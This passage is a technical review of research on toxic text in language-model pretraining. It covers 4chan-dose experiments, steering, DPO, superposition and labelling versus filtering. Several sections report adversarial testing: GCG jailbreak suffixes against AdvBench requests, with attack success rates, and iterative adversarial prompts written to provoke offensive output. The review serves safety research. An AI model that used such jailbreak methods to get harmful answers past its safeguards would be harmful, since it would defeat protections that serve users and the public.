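The 4chan text covers three and a half years of posts on /pol/, the site's "politically incorrect" board. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the board, and the rewritten pairs scored lower for toxicity than conversations the same model wrote from scratch. Such rewritten posts would make a good control for Li's experiment, because they should keep much of the forum's subject matter but lose most of its hostility.

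The doses are approximate, because the reported token totals don't match the stated percentages, whether those are read as shares of the whole mixture or of the clean text. The "10%" model, which features in most of the results, may therefore have been trained on slightly more or less than 10% toxic text.

### What the base models write

The team tested each model on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They don't explain how they combine the scores of the continuations into one figure, so the numbers are useful for comparing their own models with each other but not with Longpre's or Welbl's.

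Without detoxification, the model trained with 10% 4chan text had a toxicity score of 49.5 on ToxiGen prompts, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. The increase was larger on RealToxicityPrompts, from 31.2 to 46.1. Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts kept rising as the share of 4chan text increased up to 20%.

General ability barely changed. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 51% or 52% at every dose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the scores were:

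| 4chan share | MMLU accuracy | Points above the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 31.5% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 32.1% | 0.9 |
| 15% | 32.4% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 31.4% | 0.2 |

This table compares checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens. The models with more 4chan text had therefore trained on less C4, and extra training can't explain the rise in scores. But the rise is only 1.6 points, and all six models score not far above the 25% expected from guessing. We can't learn much from models this weak about how toxic text affects knowledge in a capable one.

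The base models also got better at recognising toxicity as more toxic text was added, in line with Longpre's results. Li's team used a different test, showing the model four worked examples and then asking whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, yes or no.

### What happens after detoxification

The team then tried four ways of making the models less toxic.

The simplest is a prompt. They put an instruction in front of the text that asks for respectful, unbiased output without toxic content.

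Another is activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. The version here is inference-time intervention, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop in 2023 to make models more truthful. It works like this:

1. Train a linear probe on each attention head to separate toxic texts from benign ones. The probe gives a direction in the head's activation space that runs from benign to toxic.
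2. Keep the heads whose probes are most accurate. The team kept 30 of the 384.
3. At every step of generation, shift the activations of those heads away from the toxic side.

The shift changes an activation x to x + αd, where d is a step along the head's non-toxic direction and α is the strength. The team tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong.

The other two methods retrain the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The team used general collections of instructions, code and ranked answers for this training, so neither method specifically targets toxicity.

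This table compares the clean model with the 10% model. The loss figures come from a sample of OpenWebText.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10%: ToxiGen | 10%: RealToxicityPrompts | 10%: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
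| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The 10% model does worse than the clean model on both tests without treatment, but better on both with any of the treatments. Even the prompt, which takes little effort to add, nearly halved the 10% model's score on RealToxicityPrompts (46.08 to 24.84), though it barely changed the clean model's (31.15 to 31.00).

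DPO also affected the 10% model far more than the clean one, lowering the clean model's scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points and the 10% model's by 22 on ToxiGen and 33 on RealToxicityPrompts. The team suggests that a model has to represent toxicity clearly before training can counteract it. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning draws every model towards the polite style of its examples, so the model that starts furthest away changes the most. That would explain why the 10% model's scores fall to the clean model's level, but not why they end up well below it.

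#### The best dose

Steering worked best on the 10% model. Beyond that dose the toxicity of the steered models went up again, although it stayed below that of the clean model under the same steering. SFT and DPO show the same dip, with the lowest scores at 10% or 15%:

| 4chan share | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
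| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

The gains after SFT are about two points at best. They could easily be noise, because there are only two training runs per dose and no reported spread for these figures, although the smooth curve is slight evidence of a real effect. The gains after DPO are much too large to dismiss as noise. At the best dose, toxicity is 31% lower than the clean model's on ToxiGen and 56% lower on RealToxicityPrompts.

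More than half of the DPO gain on RealToxicityPrompts came with the first 5% of 4chan text. Anyone deciding whether to filter ordinary web data, which is a few per cent toxic at most, needs results for doses between the first two rows of the table, but the team trained no models there. Their claim to give a "definitive answer" on filtering therefore goes too far. They show that adding a large amount of 4chan text to a clean corpus can give better results than the clean corpus alone, for one small model and one source of abuse. They say that developers should find the right amount by experiment, and that they chose 25% as the upper limit only to be sure of including the best dose.

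#### Jailbreaks

The team also ran a test closer to safety in the usual sense. They attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They used 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| | No steering | Strong steering |
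|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 80% | 46% |
| 10% model | 82% | 38.5% |

Toxic pretraining data gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, the 10% model did better by 7.5 points, or 15 requests out of 200. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so the gap is roughly one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. Strong steering also did far more damage to the 10% model's general ability, as measured by its loss, and a damaged model may give fewer harmful answers because it answers everything less well.

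### Comparing models at equal cost

Detoxification usually makes text less coherent, so *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) plots each method's toxicity against its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). The steering results here need the same check. Strong steering lowers the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 2.63 but raises its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model gives each token, on geometric average, 54% of the probability it gave without steering. Garbled text can get a low toxicity score, and Li's team report no human ratings of the output.

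The comparison is less fair than the labels "weak", "medium" and "strong" suggest, because the same nominal strength raised the 10% model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's. Medium steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.12 and the 10% model's by 0.23, while strong steering raised them by 0.28 and 0.61. Some of the 10% model's advantage in the table therefore comes from stronger steering.

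Among the medium and strong settings, strong steering of the clean model (2.88) and medium steering of the 10% model (2.85) are closest in loss. At these settings, the 10% model does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8, where lower is better) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Linear interpolation between neighbouring settings of the clean model refines this comparison. At a loss of 2.85, the clean model would score about 21.4 on ToxiGen and 14.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, where it ties with the 10% model. At a loss of 2.65, which the 10% model has under weak steering, the clean model would score about 34.5 and 23.9, against 16.3 and 20.1 for the 10% model. Toxic pretraining data therefore helps on both tests when steering is weak, but only on ToxiGen when steering is strong.

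Overlap between the training and test texts may explain the difference between the tests. Li's team trained their probes on 8,960 ToxiGen texts and also tested the steered models on ToxiGen prompts. They don't spell out whether the steering directions came from those probes, or whether they kept the test prompts separate. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) does keep them separate, using 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic passages to build the steering direction, another 100 toxic ones to choose the settings, and a further 100 for the test. If the ToxiGen texts overlapped in Li's experiment, the results on RealToxicityPrompts would be the fairer guide to how well steering works.

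The other treatments support the claim better when the two models have similar losses. With the prompt, both models have a loss of 2.62, and the 10% model is less toxic on both tests. With DPO, the losses are 2.71 and 2.73, and the 10% model is much less toxic on both tests, including RealToxicityPrompts, where heavy steering gave it no advantage. DPO therefore provides the best support for the claim, though the paper devotes much less space to it than to steering.

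Weak steering of the 10% model gives lower toxicity and lower loss than SFT on the clean model, DPO on the clean model, or two methods that label the training text with its toxicity (covered in the next section). Li's team write that it beats all the baselines on toxicity and has the lowest loss, but this isn't true of steering the clean model, which at the strong setting scores 13.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, against 20.1 for the weakly steered 10% model.

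### Why toxic data might make toxicity easier to remove

#### Superposition

As a language model reads, its internal state at each point in the text is a long list of numbers (1,024 in OLMo-1B), which can be pictured as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the state along one direction makes the model's output more toxic, for example, and moving it along another makes it more formal. Researchers call this a linear representation of the concept.

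A model has to represent far more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, 1,024 dimensions would hold only 1,024 features. To fit more, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) sets out the idea.

When feature directions overlap, steering along one also changes the others. Suppose the unit vectors for toxicity and an unrelated feature have a dot product of 0.3. A push of 8 units along the toxicity direction then also moves the state 2.4 units along the other. The model becomes less toxic, but the unrelated feature changes too, which raises the loss.

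Li's team define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The absolute value is there because a direction that points exactly the opposite way is also fully entangled, as pushing along one always moves the state along the other. E(i) is 0 if feature i is at right angles to everything else, and 1 if it shares its line with another feature.

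Suppose three features lie along lines in a flat plane. If the lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from each, the third feature's entanglement falls to cos 80° ≈ 0.17, which makes it easier to steer. The entanglement of the other two rises to cos 20° ≈ 0.94, which makes them harder to steer.

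There is a limit to how well a model can do overall. With N features in M dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound says that the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three features in a plane this gives √(1/4) = 0.5, the even arrangement above.

The team hypothesizes that models represent rare features less distinctly than common ones. If a filtered corpus contains little toxic text, the model may represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with more common concepts, and pushing the model strongly away from toxicity will then damage those concepts too. Training on more toxic text should give toxicity its own direction.

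#### The toy experiment

To test the link between rarity and entanglement, the team built a tiny model in which they controlled every feature. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which step through the same four symbols in different orders. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D, and another A, C, B, D. After an A, the model can predict the next symbol only by keeping track of which chain is running. Each chain produces four sequences, one for each starting point, and the team counted each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12. Their transformer had four layers and only four dimensions in which to represent these features. The Welch bound for this case is √(8/44) ≈ 0.43.

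They then made one chain rarer than the other two in the training data, by varying amounts, and trained ten models at each setting. They trained linear probes on the models' internal states to find the feature directions.

The features of the common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare chain's features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the level of the others as the chain's share of the data grew, so rarity causes entanglement in this toy model.

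But the toy result extends only to the point where the three chains are equally common, so it doesn't explain why toxicity rose in the steered OLMo models once toxic text exceeded 10% of the pretraining data. This is most likely because the base model becomes more toxic with each addition and steering can't fully offset the increase.

#### Evidence from the larger models

Nobody knows the full set of features in a real language model, so the team couldn't measure entanglement in OLMo-1B. They used the accuracy of their ToxiGen probes instead. Average probe accuracy across all heads was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher in the 25% model than in the clean model (95% confidence interval, p = 0.0002). The average gain is small, but more of it comes from the top of the range, where the 25% model has more heads with very accurate probes. Those heads matter more than the average because steering uses only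 the 30 best.

High probe accuracy doesn't establish low entanglement, though, because a probe can separate toxic from benign text very well along a direction that also overlaps with several other concepts. The loss after steering is a more direct test, and its results are mixed. Adding toxic data improved the trade-off between toxicity and loss at every steering strength on ToxiGen, but only at the weak setting on RealToxicityPrompts. The probe comparison is also limited because it covers 0% and 25% toxic data, while steering worked best at 10%.

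The team also trained new probes on a set of online comments and, for the most accurate layer, listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the probe's toxicity direction. They count about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model. Most tokens on both lists are fragments with no obvious link to abuse, like "buf" or "ord". The 25% model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Steering away from such a direction could make a model avoid mentioning these groups, though Li's team didn't check for this. Welbl's team found a similar problem in text from filtered models, where the classifier's false alarms clustered around the word "gay".

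#### Frequency and linear representations of facts

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence that models form cleaner representations of things that appear often in pretraining data. The researchers studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind of fact, they looked for a single linear map (a matrix plus a constant) that takes the model's internal state for the subject, such as Miles Davis, to its state for the answer, trumpet. They then used the map to edit the state and checked whether the model would give a different, chosen answer, such as guitar. Their main score, which they call causality, is the share of edits that succeed.

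They also counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the training data of two OLMo models and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they counted from the training batches, so they could track the relationship during training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Causality correlated more strongly with the number of joint appearances (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality was over 0.9 above a threshold of about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo with 1 billion. It didn't matter whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

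This fits Li's hypothesis, and the higher threshold for the smallest model suggests that small models need more examples. However, the finding is a correlation, since Merullo and colleagues didn't alter any training data. They also studied only factual relations and left other kinds of concept for later work.

If 0.6% of C4 documents are toxic, as Welbl's team measured, and those documents are of average length, then 20.1 billion tokens of C4 contain about 120 million toxic tokens. Toxicity in C4 is therefore far more common than the facts that the models failed to represent linearly. The weakest example was the link between stars and their constellations, with about 21 joint appearances for each pair. If the thresholds carried over even roughly to toxicity, a model trained on plain C4 would already have seen enough abuse to represent it linearly, and the benefit of 4chan text would need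 a different explanation. But the thresholds are for pairs of names and may not carry over to something as varied as hostility.

### Later experiments

Researchers have cited Li's result more often than they have retested it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites it together with *Safety Pretraining* as evidence that toxic content in pretraining data makes models safer by helping them learn what bad output looks like. That goes slightly beyond what Li's team showed. Almost all of their tests measured toxic wording, and in their one test with harmful requests, the 10% model was no safer than the clean one until they steered it.

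The closest thing to a larger follow-up is Sam, Goyal and colleagues' *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times Li's total. One model had the full mixture from the beginning, while the others started on only safe text and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of training, or never. The mixture added harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. One version also marked harmful passages with a special token.

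With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, the most likely to go along with the opening of a harmful request. Sam and colleagues see this as support for Li's finding. It does suggest, at a more realistic scale, that a model with no exposure to harmful material handles it badly. But the exposure in their experiment came with explanations and refusals, and a model may benefit from those without benefiting from raw abuse.

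They also trained linear probes on the final layer to separate safe from unsafe web pages. The earlier in training the mixture was introduced, the better the probes worked, which is similar to what Li's team found. But better separation didn't always bring safer behaviour. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that got the mixture after 20% or 60% of training, although the model that had it from the start separated the two kinds of page more cleanly. Starting early helped only with a special generation method that drops any draft where the model gives a high probability to the token that marks harmful text. This also helps explain Li's results, since a clear internal representation of harm is useful to methods that read it or act on it, like steering, but may do nothing during ordinary generation.

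Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that a smaller dose of related text can change how a model responds to DPO. They made six copies of a version of OLMo-2-1B that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, about 1% as many, from a different source. One copy got ordinary educational web pages, and another got "safety" text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The other four got differently filtered web text, writing about how AI should behave, mathematics, or synthetic textbooks. All six then went through the same SFT, which included training in refusals, and the same DPO.

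After SFT the six models were within about a point of each other on refusals, ability and following instructions. DPO then made all of them less likely to refuse harmful requests, but not equally. These are the percentage points of refusal that two of the models lost, averaged over three runs:

| Test | Web text | Safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
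| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Overall | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The other four sources gave little or no protection. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for set phrases like "I cannot". This method can misclassify answers, but a separate classifier agreed with it on 97% to 99% of them. The effect also appeared in a second family of models, and when the further training was reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems instead.

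In both this study and Li's, pretraining text made little or no difference after SFT but a large difference after DPO. Both teams used preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Training on these pairs reduced toxic wording in Li's models and weakened refusals in Lu's, so the same data can make a model more polite and more willing to help with something harmful.

In Lu's experiment, the protection went away when the safety text came before the filtered web text instead of after it. It also faded almost to nothing when the final window of safety text was only a few hundredths of a per cent of the text before it. Li's team report only the amount of 4chan text, so their results can't show whether its place in training mattered. Lu's safety text always paired harmful scenarios with criticism of them, and none of the six copies trained on the scenarios alone, so it is unclear whether the scenarios or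 the criticism provided the protection.

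## Does labelling toxic text work better than deleting it?

Labelling beat deletion in the two experiments that compared them directly, both from 2023. Models trained on labelled text wrote less toxic text than models trained on filtered text, and they lost little or no general ability. But the advantage depends on prompting the model with the label for acceptable text. One of the experiments also tested the models without that label, and the filtered models were less toxic.

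### How conditional training works

In conditional training, Korbak and colleagues put the "good" token in front of every sentence whose Detoxify score was below a threshold and the "bad" token in front of the rest. An invented passage, with invented scores, would come out like this:

| Token in front | Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| good | The council votes on the bike lane on Tuesday. | 0.0004 |
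| bad | Only an idiot would want one there. | 0.94 |
| good | The meeting starts at seven. | 0.0003 |

The tokens and sentences form one continuous string, and training maximises the log-probability of that string:

L(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ) = Σᵢ [log π(cⁱ | all before) + log π(xⁱ | all before, cⁱ)]

where xⁱ is the i-th sentence and cⁱ is its token. The part with xⁱ trains the model to write a sentence that suits its token. The part with cⁱ trains it to predict, from the text so far, whether the next sentence will be good or bad.

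When the team generated text after the "good" token, they set the probability of both control tokens to zero. Otherwise the model, which had learned to predict these tokens like any others, could produce a "bad" token partway through and continue with an insult. In training, they left a random 1% of sentences without a token. This slightly improved general ability, perhaps because the model stayed familiar with text that has no control tokens.

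#### Why the "good" token acts like a filter

Let p(x) be the probability of a sentence x, given the text before it. By Bayes' rule, its probability after the "good" token is

p(x | good) = p(good | x) · p(x) / p(good)

The threshold makes p(good | x) equal to 1 for an acceptable sentence and 0 for any other. Conditioning on "good" therefore divides the probability of each acceptable sentence by p(good), so that the total is still 1, and reduces the probability of every other sentence to zero. Deleting the bad sentences from the training data would give the same distribution.

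Suppose 60% of replies to a certain forum post are thanks, 30% are polite disagreement and 10% are insults. After the "good" token the probabilities become 67%, 33% and 0. A real classifier makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of the insults and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies, the chance of an insult after the "good" token is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 1.1%

which is the formula for the dose that remains after filtering, applied to a single reply.

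Conditional training, which labels toxic text instead of deleting it, keeps everything a model could learn from a toxic page, including its facts, its vocabulary and what abuse looks like. It also keeps acceptable sentences that come after abusive ones, such as a calm answer to an insult, which a filter that deletes whole documents would remove. These benefits depend on the model accurately learning the distribution of text under each label, and a small model only approximates it.

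### Where the idea came from

Labels of this kind predate the concern with toxicity. CTRL, a 2019 language model, was pretrained on documents that each began with a control code, such as the source's domain, so that users could choose a style by starting their prompt with the matching code. Gehman and colleagues used these codes to test CTRL in a web setting and a Wikipedia setting. In the same 2020 paper, they took a random sample of about 150,000 documents, put a token in front of each marking it as toxic or non-toxic, and pretrained GPT-2 further on them.

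Korbak's team made two changes. They used the tokens from the start of pretraining, and they labelled individual sentences, which they found worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

### The 2023 comparison of five methods

Korbak and colleagues tested whether pretraining could take account of human preferences without discarding data. They compared standard pretraining with five alternatives on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. For the first two tasks, they used 1.95 million documents from the Pile.

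All five methods use a reward R(xⁱ) for each sentence. For toxicity, the reward is the negative of the Detoxify score, so it ranges from −1 (certainly toxic) to 0 (certainly not toxic). Conditional training turns the reward into a token, as described above. The other four methods work as follows.

Filtering keeps a document only if the average reward of its sentences is above a threshold t:

L(x) = log π(x) if the average of R(xⁱ) > t, and 0 otherwise

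Unlikelihood training treats acceptable sentences normally but trains the model away from the tokens of bad ones:

L(x) = Σ log π(xⁱ | all before), over good sentences, + α Σ log(1 − π(token | all before)), over every token of the bad sentences

The logarithm of 1 − π is close to 0 when the model gives a token a low probability, and strongly negative when it gives the token a high one. The penalty is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, and 2.3 for one with probability 0.9. It is therefore largest for the most predictable words in a toxic sentence, which include harmless ones like "the" and "of".

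Reward-weighted regression keeps every sentence but gives toxic ones less weight:

L(x) = Σᵢ log π(xⁱ | all before) · exp(R(xⁱ)/β)

The constant β sets how sharply the weight falls. For toxicity the team chose β = 1, which gives a harmless sentence a weight of 1 and the most toxic sentence possible a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. A model trained with these weights will still learn to write abuse, because even the most toxic sentences count more than a third as much as harmless ones.

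Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward with the advantage A, the difference between the sentence's reward and the reward V that the model expected at that point:

L(x) = α Σ log π(token | all before) · exp(A/β) − (1 − α) Σ (V − R(xⁱ))²

The squared term trains the model to predict the reward accurately. If the model expects a reward of −0.8 in an abusive thread, a mildly rude reply with a reward of −0.3 has an advantage of 0.5 and, with β = 1, a weight of 1.65. A harmless sentence gets a lower weight on a page where the model already expected harmless text.

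#### Toxicity

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering had the second-lowest score among the methods that kept the model's general ability. The scores for conditional training and filtering fell throughout training without levelling off. Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity greatly. The two weighted methods improved only slightly on standard pretraining, as the arithmetic above suggests.

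The thresholds behind these results were extremely strict: 0.00056 for conditional training and 0.00078 for filtering. These numbers only make sense as toxicity scores, because rewards are never positive. In conditional training, a sentence that Detoxify considers 0.1% likely to be toxic would get the "bad" token, so most sentences labelled "bad" are probably harmless. The usual cut-off in the filtering studies, 0.5, is about 900 times the conditional training threshold.

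The comparison also gave conditional training an advantage unrelated to labels, because conditional training worked on single sentences while the filter worked on whole documents. A filter that dropped only the bad sentences would have been a closer match, but the comparison did not include one. A newer paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), tests a filter that removes individual tokens. In experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method worked with cheap, imperfect labels and grew more effective as the models got larger. But it targeted medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the paper doesn't show how token filtering would compare with labelling for toxic text.

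#### General ability

Korbak's team measured ability in several ways, including distance from GPT-3, a much larger model. They drew 4,096 texts from GPT-3 and averaged the log of the ratio between the probability GPT-3 gave each text and the probability their own model gave it. This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and lower is better. On the toxicity task, conditional training had the best combination of low toxicity and low divergence of all the alternatives. On the other two tasks, filtering reduced ability more than any other method did.

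They also fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with three runs each. These are the averages for the models from the toxicity experiment:

| Pretraining | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 |
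| None (random starting parameters) | 53.4 |

Conditional training and filtering differ by 0.4 points here, less than the spread of 0.5 to 0.6 between repeated runs, so this test doesn't separate them. The difference was clearer on LAMBADA, where conditional training scored slightly higher than standard pretraining and every other method lost accuracy. Unlikelihood training did very badly.

Large batches may have made the weighted methods look worse than they are. For toxicity, they were trained with batches 16 times larger than the other methods, so the model received a sixteenth as many updates from the same number of tokens. On the personal-information task, they used the normal batch size and scored 70.1 and 72.7 on GLUE, close to the 72.1 of standard pretraining. The β settings also differed between the tasks, so batch size is only a likely explanation.

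Conditional training made the model use a narrower range of words, but the team saw no sign of its text degenerating into repetition.

#### Adversarial prompts

A model that rarely produces toxic text without a prompt may still do so when a user tries to provoke it. To test this, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, write prompts likely to get an offensive continuation. They showed it the most successful prompts so far as examples, asked for more, and repeated this for ten rounds.

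Conditional training and filtering were robust, and the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was still up to ten times lower than the standard model's. Unlikelihood training was the most robust by a wide margin. With the most effective openings the search found, continuations averaged 0.96 for standard pretraining, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. The unlikelihood model did badly on LAMBADA, so some of its robustness may come from writing less well overall. Scores rose in every round for every method and showed no sign of levelling off after ten.

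#### Feedback from the start or only at the end

Developers normally pretrain on unlabelled text and correct the model afterwards. To imitate this, the team took the standard model after 50% or 90% of its training and continued separately with each of the five methods. All models trained on the same total number of tokens.

Using conditional training from the start always gave better scores than adding feedback late, and the gap was wider when feedback was used only for the last 10% of training. For personal information, models leaked 0.0013 items per character with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. Models given feedback late were also easier to provoke with adversarial prompts. On the personal information task, a model that had conditional training throughout took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the score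 that a model given feedback late reached after one.

Both late phases are long by normal standards. The team cite earlier work that spent between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget on fine-tuning. But the comparison puts the late-phase models at a disadvantage, because a model that has trained without control tokens has to learn two new symbols. For about the first 100 million tokens after the switch, roughly a third of the shorter phase, the team saw the model get worse both in general ability and at avoiding unwanted text.

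The late phase also used web text with feedback signals, not the example conversations or ranked answers that developers use today. The team also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because the results weren't competitive. So the experiment shows that labels work better early than late, but not that they beat modern post-training. Sam and colleagues also point out that the result comes from models of only about 100 million parameters.

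### Labels in plain words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested labelling at a much larger scale. The team, from NVIDIA, trained models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, about 90 times as many as Korbak's team used. Instead of new symbols they used ordinary text, in two versions:

- MEDA puts a score in front of the text, either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5".
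- INST puts a phrase there, such as "This is a non-toxic post." or an instruction to complete the text in a toxic manner.

They cut the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. Splitting a document can change its score. One document of about 9,900 characters scored 0.09 as a whole and 0.24 when they averaged the scores of its pieces. Of all samples, 4.1% scored 0.5 or more, and the team labelled nine in ten of these as toxic. About a third of the corpus scored below 0.1, and they labelled nine in ten of these samples as non-toxic with INST and half with MEDA. They left samples between 0.1 and 0.5 unchanged. About 35% of all samples carried a label with INST and 21% with MEDA.

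The filtered model for comparison lost the toxic samples and got the same number of non-toxic ones in their place. At 8.3 billion parameters, the results on RealToxicityPrompts and other tests were:

| Model | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Benchmark accuracy | Toxicity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | 0.43 | 64.9% | 54.7 |
| Filtered | 0.28 | 0.39 | 64.8% | 61.0 |
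| INST, no phrase in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.41 | 65.3% | 61.7 |
| INST, non-toxic phrase in the prompt | 0.11 | 0.28 | not tested | not tested |

With the phrase, INST models were far less toxic than filtered ones. If the 25 continuations were independent, toxicity probabilities of 0.35, 0.28 and 0.11 would correspond to a 1.7%, 1.3% and 0.5% chance of each one being toxic. Averaged over the four smaller set-ups, INST with the phrase cut toxicity probability by 61%, MEDA with its score by 54% and filtering by 17%. Without the phrase, filtering did better in all five set-ups.

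The experiment did not test a standard model with the same phrase in its prompt, so some of the gain might come from the phrase alone. In Li's 4chan experiment, a polite instruction hardly changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, so the missing comparison would probably not overturn the result.

The filter was also mild. When Prabhumoye's team lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 on the smallest model, toxicity probability fell from 0.29 to 0.23, against 0.36 with no filter. INST with the phrase reached 0.15 on the same model. A stricter filter might have come closer to that, but the team stopped at 0.35 because it was getting hard to find enough non-toxic text to replace what the filter removed.

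The last column shows toxicity recognition, measured as the area under the ROC curve for spotting offensive text after 32 worked examples. Most of these models scored barely above 50, the level of guessing, so the results are too weak to show whether filtering helps, although it appears to, contrary to Longpre's results.

#### How much text needs a label

The team also varied how many of the clean samples got the non-toxic label. These are toxicity probabilities for the 357-million-parameter model, with the label in the prompt:

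| Clean samples that got the label | Score (MEDA) | Phrase (INST) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

When INST and MEDA labelled the same share of the text, the wording of the label made little difference, so INST's overall lead seems to come mostly from labelling more samples. Even the lightest version, which labelled under 8% of the corpus, cut toxicity probability by more than a third. However, using the raw Perspective score to two decimal places as the label cut toxicity by only 7%, against 36% for MEDA's two fixed values. With exact scores, the model gets far fewer examples of each label and has no indication that 0.07 and 0.08 mean nearly the same thing.

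Labelling only a small share of the pretraining data can be enough. According to Korbak and colleagues, the developers of PaLM 2, a large model that Google released in 2023, got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the data. This evidence is hard to check. According to a review of data documentation in *Dolma* (2024), the paper behind an open collection of three trillion tokens, Google identified toxic text with Perspective but did not report the threshold, the unit of text it scored or other details needed to repeat the method.

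### Web addresses as labels

A label can also come from a document's source instead of a toxicity classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They did this for the first 90% of training and used plain documents for the last 10%, a stage they call cooldown. Unlike Korbak's team, they didn't train the model to predict the label, because early tests showed that this made the model slightly less capable.

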